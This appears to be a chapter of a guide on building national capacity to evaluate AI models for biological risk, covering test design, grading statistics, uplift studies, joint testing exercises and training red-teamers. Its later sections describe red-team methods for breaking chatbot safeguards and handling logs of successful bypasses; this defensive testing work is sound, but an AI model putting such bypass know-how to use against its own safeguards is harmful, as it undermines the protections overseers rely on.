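The agency first surveys the AI tools that people in the country use for biology. It asks laboratories, universities, hospitals and companies which tools they have, what they use them for, whether they run them on their own computers or through a website, and whether they have modified them. The questions should be concrete. According to Digital Watch, Suryesh told the panel that most scientists don't realise that what they type into ChatGPT, or get out of a biological design tool, could be harmful. If a survey asks whether they use "dual-use AI", many will sincerely answer no. A survey of licensed laboratories alone would also miss the amateur biology and small commercial work that Suryesh said the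 government doesn't fully oversee.

Next, the agency writes down who oversees each use. Often it will find that nobody does. NTI's *Risky Business* found that 27% of 141 countries in the Global South, or about 38, had a national AI strategy, and that none of the strategies addressed biosecurity. The count seems to date from before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, so the numbers have probably changed. Richer countries have gaps too. Manlangit and colleagues found no binding rule in the United States or Britain that applies when an AI model produces a protein design. Existing controls start later, when someone orders DNA or begins regulated research. An agency with no AI law can similarly use its existing powers over laboratory licences, permits and grants.

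Someone in each country also has to receive warnings from abroad. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) advises each government to designate one institution as its official technical contact on AI and biological risk. Designating a contact costs little, and a developer that discovers misuse in a country would then know whom to call.

The agency then lists the decisions that an evaluation could inform, with who will make each one and when. It can postpone an evaluation if nobody can name the decision it would inform. If a laboratory wants advice on using chatbots, someone can prepare it from published reports. A research council deciding on a grant for a new protein model needs the model classified by level of concern. A ministry about to launch a health chatbot in a local language may need a test, because nobody else is likely to have run one.

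*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a method from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI that helps to define each case. The method separates what a model can do, who might misuse it and under what conditions. A model's capabilities are much the same everywhere, so an agency can take that information from other bodies' reports. The potential misusers and the conditions depend on the country. For example, a model that helps to plan laboratory work matters more where many people have access to a laboratory.

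The last step is to compare the evidence each decision needs with what the agency has. Training can teach a microbiologist to read a paper on an AI model, but it can't supply a missing law, a server or a developer who responds to questions. If the main gap is legal, the institution should ask the funder for help drafting legislation before it accepts a course in red-teaming.

### Donor priorities and local priorities

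Donors often design programmes around their own security. The US notices did so openly in their aims and country lists. RAND (2026) proposes nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks and finds that several become less effective if the United States acts alone. On this reasoning, an evaluator in Guinea contributes to American security. That gives Washington a reason to pay for the training, but it is little help in deciding what Guinea most needs.

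People from partner countries have pointed to other problems. Wilmot James, a former South African member of parliament, was concerned about security at laboratories built during Covid-19. At the Indian panel, a speaker whom the moderator called P.T. talked about outbreaks. Digital Watch recorded the argument that data hoarding and incompatible reporting had led to deaths during Covid-19, and that poorer parts of Southeast Asia, such as Cambodia, had suffered most. P.T. wanted countries to adopt common data standards and to negotiate legal agreements on data sharing before an emergency. Neither James nor P.T. said that these problems should take priority over AI evaluation. Officials may rank outbreaks higher without saying so, since a ministry has little to gain from criticising a funder in public.

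Suryesh objected that imported methods may not fit. He said institutions in India vary widely in money, expertise and compliance, and that safety frameworks from rich countries might become "more performative than functional" there. For example, an agency could hold a red-teaming workshop and report the attendance to the donor without changing how it works. He also noted that nobody can turn a digital design into a virus without a physical laboratory. That supports spending on laboratory security, where national agencies already have some authority.

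Yet he also called for more investment in domestic evaluation, arguing that countries in the Global South mostly import AI and so have to work out where to put safeguards as it arrives. He is probably Suryesh Namdeo of the Indian Institute of Science, who signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* on AI and the life sciences. Other organisations from partner countries agree. CECIDE, which works in Guinea and Switzerland, and the United Services Institution of India endorsed INHR's advice that governments should oversee or develop their own capacity to red-team general and biological models. But an endorsement takes little effort, and the advice is for governments in general and doesn't cover how to choose between red-teaming and a cholera campaign that needs the same staff.

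The case for doing critical reading and sorting locally is strong. Together they take a few weeks a year, and a foreign institute can't do the sorting alone because it doesn't know which tools local laboratories use. The case for designing tests and running uplift studies locally is much weaker, because SecureBio's results on what a model can do apply in Guinea as much as in the United States, and repeating the work would take scarce specialists away from outbreaks. The case for running existing tests falls between these two, and doing so is probably worthwhile where the language or local use differs from anything the developer has tested.

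Some projects serve both sets of priorities. NTI recommends screening DNA orders and investing in public health, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI. Evaluation skills are also useful in outbreak monitoring. P.T. warned that outbreak-monitoring systems trained on unrepresentative data will perform worse in the places that most need them. Someone who has learned to test a model with a fixed set of questions and score its answers could help check such a system before a health ministry relied on it.

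### An invented example: an agency with four staff

The agency and all the figures in this example are invented. The agency licenses 38 laboratories and employs a director who trained as a vet, two microbiologists who do inspections, and a lawyer. A donor offers it $150,000 over two years to set up a national AI red team.

The agency starts with a survey, and 29 laboratories reply. Of these, 24 use general chatbots, mostly to draft procedures and reports, and six predict protein structures through a website. One university group has downloaded an open-weight protein model and trained it further on livestock data, and it plans to release its version. The agency can attach conditions to a laboratory's licence and advises the research council on grants, but it has no power over any AI developer.

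The agency has three decisions to make within a year: what to tell laboratories about chatbots, whether to object to the university releasing its model, and how to advise a health ministry that wants to apply for a restricted biology model. Published reports cover most of what it needs for the chatbots and the restricted model, and it can use the RAND Europe method for the university's model. The reports don't establish whether chatbots refuse dangerous requests as reliably in the national language as in English, which matters because several laboratories work mainly in the national language.

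Four people working 220 days each provide 880 working days a year. Inspections, licences and outbreaks take about 90% of them, which leaves 88 days. The director allocates these as follows:

| Work | Days a year |
|---|---|
| Reading evaluation reports and advising laboratories | 20 |
| Sorting the tools in use locally, twice a year | 30 |
| Repeating the survey | 10 |
| Running one existing refusal test in the national language, with a university computing department | 20 |
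| Reserve | 8 |

The agency therefore chooses level 2, with one small project at level 3 that depends on the university's programmer and server. It declines to design tests or run an uplift study. The director asks the donor to pay for the programmer's time, secure storage for the list of tools, and new locks for the three laboratories with the worst inspection results. The donor agrees to everything except the locks, which its rules don't cover, so the director has to look for that money elsewhere.

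Two people learn each task, because one resignation would cut the agency's staff by a quarter. If the university's model scores high for misuse-relevant capability, the agency will ask the group to delay the release and will refer the model to a foreign institute with the right specialists, rather than try to prove the danger by experiment. After a year, the director will consider a higher level only if at least two decisions have stalled because they needed a test that nobody else had run.

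## Training people to evaluate AI systems for biological risk

A trainee can learn almost the whole evaluation procedure on harmless material. For example, an instructor might write 100 questions about food fermentations that failed, such as why a batch of yoghurt didn't set. The trainee puts the questions to a chatbot, grades the answers and writes up the result. The class can discuss every answer openly. A real test for biological risk follows the same steps, but the owner of the questions often restricts who may see them.

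### Stating the threat and the decision

The evaluator begins by writing down who might misuse the AI system, what they would try to do and which step they couldn't complete without help. Without this statement, a test score is not evidence about risk. According to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, a system's higher score on knowledge questions may mean little if the person misusing it still lacks materials, practical skill or a laboratory. Evidence that the system can work out why an experiment failed may mean more, if troubleshooting is the step that would otherwise stop them.

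The evaluator also records the decision that the result will inform. Suppose a health ministry has to decide by June whether to launch a chatbot in the national language for hospital laboratories. The threat is that someone with no laboratory training gets practical advice that the chatbot should refuse to give.

Beginners tend to start with whichever test they can download. Their report then gives a score for "biological risk", but nobody can say how a score ten points higher would change a ministry's decision to launch a chatbot. An instructor can catch this problem before the team runs the test by asking what result would delay the launch. A team that sets its threshold after seeing the score will be tempted to choose one that the chatbot passes.

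### Choosing a test

The right test depends on what the ministry needs to know.

| Kind of test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | How well a model answers certain written questions, compared with other models or with experts | Whether a person could use the answers in a laboratory |
| Agent task | Whether an AI system can complete a series of steps on a computer | Whether it failed for lack of ability or because a tool broke |
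| Safeguard test | How often the safeguards block harmful requests and let harmless ones through | What the model could do without the safeguards |
| Uplift study | How much access to AI changes what a particular group of people achieves | The effect on other people, on other tasks or with newer models |

Agent tasks can reveal weaknesses that single questions miss. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes a test in which agents used AI tools for protein design. The agents could operate the tools but applied their knowledge inconsistently when the work had several steps.

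Evaluators often treat a safeguard test as a test of capability, even though a model can refuse questions it could answer. The usual signs are a very low score with many refusals, or a new model that scores far below its predecessor. A low score can help rule out a capability only if the questions would have detected it and the evaluator made a proper effort to get the model's best performance. Trainees can check for this error by adding ten easy questions. If the model fails those too, the test is probably faulty.

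A small team should normally use an existing test. Even the US AI Safety Institute sought outside help to develop its tests. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) invited contractors to do this work over up to five years.

### Fixing the model version and settings

The same model can get different scores under different settings, so the evaluator records them before the run. The record should include:

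- the exact version of the model and the date
- any standing instructions that the model receives before the questions
- the reasoning effort, which controls how much work the model does before it answers
- the temperature, which controls how much its answers vary
- the tools it may use, such as web search
- which safeguards are on
- the language of the questions and the number of attempts at each.

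NTI gives the example of a tester who doesn't report whether a model's reasoning effort was set to "high" or "max", although the model scores differently on each. If a tester records only "ChatGPT, March", a colleague who repeats the test and gets a different score can't tell whether the model or the procedure changed. Web search alone accounted for the 2.4 points that OpenAI subtracted from one of SecureBio's results.

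Evaluators can't easily guess which settings will affect a model's results. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how government institutes gave AI agents a series of cybersecurity puzzles, first using the same settings throughout and then changing one setting at a time. A higher temperature made one model clearly worse and had no effect on the other. Removing individual tools and rewording the instructions made no significant difference to either. Trainees can practise changing one setting at a time with 20 yoghurt questions in an afternoon.

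### Running the test

The team first does a trial run on about ten questions so that it can fix faults before they affect the results. During the full run, the evaluator asks each question several times and saves every question and answer in its original form.

Many beginners ask each question only once, but a model's results can vary between attempts. In the cybersecurity test, two models attempted each of 79 fairly easy puzzles ten times. One model solved 45 of the puzzles on some attempts but not on others, and the other did so on 39. A team that tried each puzzle only once would have got a partly different list of solved puzzles if it had repeated the test. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and changed little after that, so five attempts may be sensible for a team with a small budget, although this rule of thumb comes from one set of puzzles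 and two models.

Technical failures are easy to mistake for safe behaviour. If a simulated email tool breaks as an agent tries to send a fraudulent message, a careless evaluator may record that the agent refused. Seah and colleagues also tested agents on ordinary office tasks, and about 30% of the harmless ones in English failed, some because of faulty tools. The usual signs of a technical failure are blank answers, error messages and identical failures across unrelated tasks. Evaluators should count these cases separately, as neither passes nor failures.

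### Grading the answers

Two people grade every answer independently, using a written guide with examples of right, wrong and borderline answers, and then compare their marks. The comparison takes only a few minutes of arithmetic, but beginners often skip it or report only the percentage of answers on which the graders agreed.

Suppose two graders mark the chatbot's answers to the 100 yoghurt questions:

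| | Second grader: correct | Second grader: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: correct | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| First grader: wrong | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers. But two people who marked 60% of the answers correct at random would also agree quite often. They would both choose "correct" 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both choose "wrong" 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), which makes 52%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

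(0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Researchers often call 0.58 moderate agreement. Both graders also arrive at a score of 60, so reporting only the totals would hide their 20 disagreements. The graders should discuss those 20 answers, improve the guide and test it on new answers, because if they regraded the same ones they would partly be remembering what they had decided.

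The correction matters most when one kind of answer is rare, as unsafe answers usually are. Imagine two graders check 100 replies to harmful requests. They agree that 94 are safe and that one is unsafe. The first grader alone marks three others unsafe, and the second alone marks two. They agree on 95% of the replies, but kappa is only about 0.26, and they agree on just one of the six replies that either marked unsafe.

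Evaluators often use another AI model as a judge because it is cheaper than a second person, but its judgments need checking, particularly in languages that AI developers have given less attention. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a comparison of answers in English and Swahili, reports 95% agreement between an AI judge and a native speaker. In one case, the judge treated "they're still learning" and a Swahili phrase meaning "it is just childishness" as similar, but the native speaker considered the Swahili much harsher. The study did not measure agreement between several human graders, so it isn't clear how reliable the human standard was.

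AI judges also have trouble with answers that begin with a warning and then give the harmful information anyway. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that these answers were the most common reason people and the judge disagreed, and that the judge often accepted them. Kenyan graders also found the opposite mistake, an answer beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") that the judge had classed as not refusing. A grader who knows the language would see this at once, so a partner institution that works in a language with few other testers can contribute a lot at this step.

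### Working out the margin of error

The chatbot answered 60 of 100 questions correctly. If these questions are a fair sample of all the questions the evaluator could have asked, the standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100, or about 0.049. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of about 9.6 percentage points, so the interval for the chatbot's true rate of correct answers runs from about 50% to 70%. If many evaluators each drew a new sample of questions and did this calculation, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

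To halve the margin, the evaluator needs four times as many questions. Asking each of the 100 questions five times shows how consistent the chatbot is on those questions, but not how it would do on others, so the results can't be treated as answers to 500 different questions. Software will still do the calculation as if they were. An interval that seems surprisingly narrow for the number of questions is often a sign of this mistake.

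The simple formula also fails when a model gets everything right or everything wrong. If a chatbot refuses all 50 harmful requests in a test, the formula gives a margin of zero, as though the chatbot could never fail. The Wilson interval, an alternative that most statistics packages include, allows for a failure rate of up to about 7% on similar requests. The ministry might still be willing to launch, but it should know about that uncertainty first.

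Suppose a newer version of the chatbot gets 63 right on the same 100 questions. The evaluator should compare the two versions question by question. Perhaps the new version correctly answered eight questions that the old one got wrong, and got five wrong that the old one had right. If there were no real difference between the versions, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than half the time, so these results are not good evidence of an improvement.

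### Comparing with human experts

A model's score of 60% on a test could be impressive or poor, depending on how well people do on the same test. The Virology Capabilities Test is the best-known biological test that has experts' scores for comparison. SecureBio designed it to measure whether a model can solve practical problems in virology laboratories, and it excludes explicitly hazardous material. According to Mueller and Donoughe, all the leading AI companies have cited SecureBio's tests in their safety documents.

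According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an AI model called Beam, virology experts wrote and reviewed the test's questions. Of the 279 questions in the full test, 172 need an image, which leaves 107 that a text-only model can attempt. Experts got 21.1% of the text-only questions right. The questions are meant to be difficult, and a specialist in one family of viruses may know little about the problems that arise with another, which may explain the low score.

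A model's score should be compared with an expert score on the same questions. An expert score on all 279 questions, for example, comes from a different test than a model's score on the 107 text questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses the text-only figure for both. SecureBio's expert baseline for GPT-6.2 Astra was slightly different, at 21.6%, probably because it used a different selection of questions. Evaluators should also check how much time the experts had and whether they could look things up.

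A score near 60% on 107 questions has a margin of error of about nine points either way. A three-point gap, such as the one SecureBio found between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra on difficult virology questions, is therefore weak evidence that the newer model is better at them. The gap between 60% and the experts' 21% is much too large to be due to chance, so it is good evidence that the model answers these questions better than the experts did. However, it doesn't show that someone using the model could do an expert's work. Mueller and Donoughe call the link between test scores and real-world risk an open question.

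A partner institution can collect its own baseline for a harmless test by asking, say, five local microbiologists to answer the questions under the same conditions as the model. Students are easier to recruit, but comparing the model with them would make it look better than it is. If the microbiologists do no better than guessing on questions that specialists consider routine, the institution has probably recruited the wrong people.

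### Reporting the limits

The final report should let a reader repeat the test and see what the result doesn't cover. In the ministry's case, the team could conclude that the chatbot, with its safeguards on, refused all 50 harmful requests in one language in March, but that its true failure rate could still be as high as 7%. They would add that they did not test long conversations or disguised requests. This would be more accurate than a sentence such as "the chatbot is safe", which is how many first reports end.

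Evaluators don't yet have an agreed format for such reports in biology. In August 2026, NTI and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, launched a working group to develop one, with technical input from SecureBio. According to the launch notice from NTI, its members will be specialists who design or run such evaluations at American, British, Chinese and EU organisations. The group plans a minimum reporting baseline, meaning the least that every report should include. A related template would have fields for:

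- the purpose of the evaluation
- the model or system tested
- the procedure
- the results
- the assumptions
- the uncertainty
- the limitations
- the decision that the result is meant to inform.

NTI cautions that better reporting can show whether two teams tested different systems or used different procedures, but not whether their tests measure the same ability. The standard will be voluntary, and the group will not certify evaluations or test individual models. Members may discuss only public information and must not share exact test questions or ways around safeguards.

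The membership includes both China and the United States, whose evaluators have had limited technical exchange. None of the four places is short of specialists, so a baseline that those members could meet easily might be too demanding for a team of two. Participation is by invitation and NTI does not publish the list of members, but organisations that work on biological evaluations can ask to join. A partner institution that has finished a test in a new language could offer it to the group. Others can already use the eight fields as headings for their own reports.

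One of the group's planned exercises would also work well in a classroom. Participants receive the same test result and decide what to do about safeguards, deployment or release. They then work out whether they disagreed about the evidence, who might misuse the system or how much risk to accept. Two sides may disagree only because they accept different levels of risk, but trainees often assume that any argument over a result is about the evidence.

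### What an uplift study costs and can detect

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough published test of whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people near Boston with little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half of the participants came from biology-related fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

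Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. The main outcome was whether they completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the sequence.

The trial was expensive. It had 39 four-hour sessions, and participants attended 37 on average. Together they spent about 22,600 hours, or some 13 working years. The researchers paid them by the hour, and at an assumed $15 an hour, their pay alone would have been about $340,000, more than twice the two-year grant in the earlier example of an agency with four staff. The team also needed a fully equipped laboratory, an ethics board, an independent statistician, a way to block AI tools for one group, and staff who could grade samples without knowing which group had produced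 them.

The trial could detect only a very large effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and chose the number of participants accordingly. So few succeeded that the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. If AI really raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would miss the effect nearly two times in three. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the researchers would have needed about 400 people in each group.

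The trial therefore does not prove that AI doesn't help, because its finding of "no significant difference" came from only nine successes among 153 people. Other results suggest some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

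The models used in the trial are now old. Participants started in June 2025 with systems such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. The newest, Claude Opus 4.1, became available four days before the trial ended and is 15 months older than GPT-6.2 Astra. Today's models might well help more, and people have had another year to learn how to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

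The trial also shows that a model can score well on expert question sets without giving a large advantage to people who don't know what to ask or how to spot a wrong answer. The researchers chose the models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test and similar tests, and these models ran without the usual filters. Yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine.

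*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on tasks that needed no laboratory. Across eight sets of biology tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The AI models often did even better alone, so the novices were not getting the best out of them. Both studies' results can be true, because answering a question about an experiment is a different task from doing the experiment. An evaluator who cited only one study would lead a minister to overestimate or underestimate the risk.

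Trainees can learn to design an uplift study by running a small one. A class of 20 could toss coins to decide who may use a chatbot. Everyone would then answer the yoghurt questions, and someone else would grade the papers without names. The result would be far too imprecise to publish, but trainees would find out how difficult it is to keep the group without the chatbot from using AI, and how much the result depends on the difficulty of the questions. Difficulty was also a problem for the researchers in Boston, who on the second day added an easier standard for moving on because so few people had passed the first task, on measuring small volumes.

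### Learning by joint testing

Government institutes have also learned by testing the same models together. An international network of AI safety institutes, founded in 2024, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has published three joint exercises, beginning with a pilot in November 2024 led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes.

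Kenya, the only African member, had a documented role in the two exercises of 2025. Neither was a biological test, but they show how institutes can divide up an evaluation and what problems they run into.

| | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, resistance to manipulation, cybersecurity | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud, cybersecurity |
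| Languages | English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Telugu |
| Material for the language tests | More than 6,000 newly translated prompts | 156 tasks in each language |
| Kenya's part | Graded and analysed the Kiswahili answers | Wrote ten fraud tasks with their tools, translated and graded in Kiswahili, helped to analyse the cybersecurity results |

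In February, the chatbots' safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English, although this varied by subject. For Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category. Vij and colleagues also describe Kiswahili answers that repeated the question, switched to English or went off topic. Graders have to decide whether such answers are safe or merely useless, and the institutes added a "not applicable" category for them during the exercise.

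The July tasks were harder to grade because the graders had to follow everything an agent did as well as read its final answer. The two AI judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kiswahili had not been among the six languages with the most disagreement in February. The models and tasks had also changed since then, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, an institute shouldn't assume that a judge that works for a chatbot will also work for an agent.

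The teams did different work. Singapore ran the main language tests in both exercises and sent the answers to the others for grading. In February, Australia and Japan repeated part of the test with the same settings on slightly different computing set-ups. In July, France tried another model and rewrote the instructions for the AI judge, while South Korea varied the temperature and model size. Graders also marked answers differently. Some forced every answer into "pass" or "fail", while others used "not applicable" freely. In February, four South Korean reviewers disagreed with one another on several answers, and one person sometimes marked the same answer differently the second time.

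Translation caused other differences. One prompt was meant to test whether a chatbot would help infringe copyright. Canadian graders noticed that it asked about a poem whose copyright had already expired in Canada, so the request was harmless there. In July, translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the tool the task relied on, and the tool failed. A biological test could have the same problem if a translator used two different words for one piece of equipment. Someone who knows both the language and laboratory work should try every translated task before the test begins.

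Kenya took on more of the design work between February and July. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews all three exercises and finds no record that Kenya ran a model in any of them. Singapore ran Kenya's ten fraud tasks on its own platform with its own scoring rules. Canada has no documented runs either, so national income can't be the whole explanation. The records don't show whether either country wanted a different role. The review covers only public documents, so Kenyan staff may have run models that those documents don't mention.

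Kenya's staff practised writing and marking a test by choosing local risks, translating and grading, and they are credited as co-authors. On the public record, they didn't practise conducting one, which includes fixing the settings, repairing tools and deciding when to repeat a run. An institute needs those skills to test the next model without waiting for an invitation. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

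Running the models need not be expensive. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation that Adan and colleagues also studied, used about 20 hours of high-end computing for a study of speech recognition in African languages. A South African team built and tested a collection of social media posts using university computers and some paid cloud services. Neither project concerned safety or biology, and very large models cost more to run. A partner institution joining an exercise could still ask for enough access to run 20 of its own tasks itself, with the lead institute's staff available to help when something breaks.

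## Training red-teamers and the staff who run safeguards

An evaluator usually gives a chatbot a fixed list of requests and counts the refusals. A red-teamer keeps trying new approaches until the safeguard fails or time runs out, which is more realistic because a person who wants to misuse the chatbot won't keep to a list. This testing can look like misuse to the developer or the police, so trainees have to learn the paperwork as thoroughly as the testing.

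### Running a red-team exercise

Consider again the health ministry's chatbot for hospital laboratories. Before anyone attacks it, the red team needs written authorisation from the ministry, which runs the chatbot, and from the developer that supplies the model, because the ministry can't permit anyone to break the developer's terms of use. The authorisation should state:

- who will do the testing and who supervises them
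- which version of the system they may test, from which accounts and on which dates
- what they may try to make the system do, and what is out of bounds
- who can stop the exercise, and how to reach that person immediately
- who owns the records and who may see the results.

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide mainly for developers, recommends that organisations consider waiving their terms of service and legal liability for red-teamers. It also recommends giving them at least as much information about the system as an attacker would have.

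A defined scope keeps red-teamers on task. In October 2024, Humane Intelligence, an organisation that runs public tests of AI, and an undisclosed US government partner held an exercise at a cybersecurity conference. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), four owners submitted models or applications, and red-teamers used a dedicated interface to try to produce outputs in six defined risk categories. The exercise wasn't about biology, but a partner institution could copy the interface, which keeps red-teamers away from other systems and makes it easier to save every attempt.

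The testers then need a harmless target. The ministry could write a page about an invented cleaning product and instruct the chatbot never to reveal the formula. If the red team gets the formula, it has shown that the ministry's instructions and filters can fail, without anyone learning anything dangerous. NIST says a stand-in must be at least as easy to achieve as the real harm. Otherwise, the team might fail at the stand-in even though a misuser could achieve the real harm.

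The exercise with the invented formula also can't test a model's refusals, because developers train models to refuse questions about real pathogens, not imaginary cleaning products. Testing refusals requires a restricted set of requests and stricter rules for handling them. Even then, the red team should not use a laboratory to check whether a dangerous answer was correct. INHR advises governments to rule out laboratory checks that could create a dangerous biological construct, and to use safe substitutes if they need experiments.

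Each entry in the log gives the time, the tester, the exact prompt and reply, the settings and the outcome. Testers also record failed attempts, which are needed to work out how often the safeguard worked. Once the chatbot reveals the formula, the tester stops and tells the supervisor. The same rule applies if the chatbot unexpectedly gives real hazardous information. The tester doesn't ask a follow-up question to see how much more it will reveal, and doesn't email the reply to a colleague for an opinion.

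Two people then grade each fault separately. A small team could use a scale like this one:

| Severity | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The chatbot confirmed that it had a secret formula but revealed none of it | Repair at the next routine update |
| Medium | A skilled tester obtained part of the formula after long effort | Repair before launch |
| High | A skilled tester obtained all of it, and could do so again | Delay the launch, or limit it to a few known users |
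| Critical | Someone with no training obtained all of it within minutes | Switch off the affected function the same day |

### Reporting a fault and testing the repair

The red team reports the fault privately to whoever can repair it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults and found that many researchers didn't know these channels existed or which one to use. Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports, which could discourage a tester whose employer or government might object. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was, but of these details, most forms have a field only for the model's name.

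Longpre and colleagues built a free alternative, a form with six required questions. It produces a report that the tester can download without leaving a copy on the server, or send to several organisations at once. Downloading is the better choice for a biological fault, because some of those organisations run public databases of AI incidents. The designers consulted mainly North American and European organisations, so they have little evidence of how well the form suits testers in places like Dhaka or Kigali.

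The same fault may affect other companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, but one private channel now exists through the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, members agreed in March 2025 to share vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and may use what they learn only for safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part. The Forum reports concrete improvements but doesn't describe them. A red team that finds a fault in a small company's regional-language model still has to work out for itself who else to tell.

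After the repair, a different tester repeats the attempts that succeeded, tries some new ones and asks a set of ordinary laboratory questions. The ordinary questions check that the chatbot is still useful, because the easiest repair is to make it refuse almost everything. If the developer never replies, the ministry can restrict or withdraw its own chatbot. Publishing the successful attempts to pressure the developer would let anyone exploit the fault.

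### What 100 failed attempts can prove

Suppose the red team makes 100 attempts and never obtains the formula. If each attempt had a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)^100. This chance drops to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295

The 95% upper bound on the safeguard's failure rate is therefore about 3%. If the true rate were higher, the team would have had more than a 95% chance of at least one success. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer, so a bound of 1% takes about 300 attempts and 0.1% takes about 3,000. The Wilson interval used earlier gives 3.7% for 100 attempts because it is two-sided and approximate. Either method is acceptable if the team names it in the report.

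A misuser can try again, so a rate of 3% isn't necessarily reassuring. At that rate, 23 independent attempts give an even chance of getting through at least once.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and typical of what misusers would do. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST has criticised common AI benchmark practices for relying on implicit assumptions, and independence is an easy one to miss. Colleagues who took the same course and share an office tend to have the same ideas. They also build on each other's attempts and abandon an approach after a few failures. If the 100 attempts are ten variations on each of ten ideas, and all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together, the team has in effect made only ten attempts, and the upper bound rises to 26%. The team can't tell from the results how similar the attempts were, because they all failed.

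No one has a complete list of possible attacks from which to draw a fair sample. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) notes that red-team results depend heavily on who does the work. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends bringing in people from different communities instead of only writing more variations on a prompt, because faults often appear differently across groups and uses. Amazon (2025) had outside red-teamers write over 9,700 prompts in 20 categories for its Nova models, and hired Deloitte separately to test for biological risks. A partner institution can't match that volume, but it could recruit a nurse, a laboratory technician, a programmer and a language teacher, and have each work alone on the first day before they compare ideas.

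An honest report might state that four testers spent five days making 100 attempts in two languages, based on 14 ideas, and didn't obtain the formula. It would give the 3% figure only alongside the assumptions behind it. A single success would prove that the safeguard can fail, without any such calculation. NIST also advises comparing the red team's skill, time and resources with those of a likely attacker, and making the team's task easier if it has less than the attacker would. For example, the developer could switch off one layer of protection so that a small team can test the next.

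### Handling information hazards

A log of successful attempts is in effect instructions for defeating a safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides results into three tiers, based on discussions among the Forum's member companies. The last column here adapts the tiers to a training programme.

| Tier | What it contains | Who would see it in training |
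|---|---|---|
| Public | The research question, general methods, harmless sample questions, main findings and limitations | Everyone |
| Trusted networks | Full descriptions of threats, detailed methods and analysis | Vetted trainees who need it for their current task |
| Private | Specific vulnerabilities and private question sets | The few people who run the test or repair the system |

A finding's sharing tier can change with the result. A finding that would normally be public stays private if it identifies a model that anyone could exploit. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that vulnerabilities can be shared more widely after a fix or a set time, such as 12 months. The time limit is hard to justify for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, because the developer can't fix their copies and the flaw may be just as useful a year later to someone who wants to misuse the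 model.

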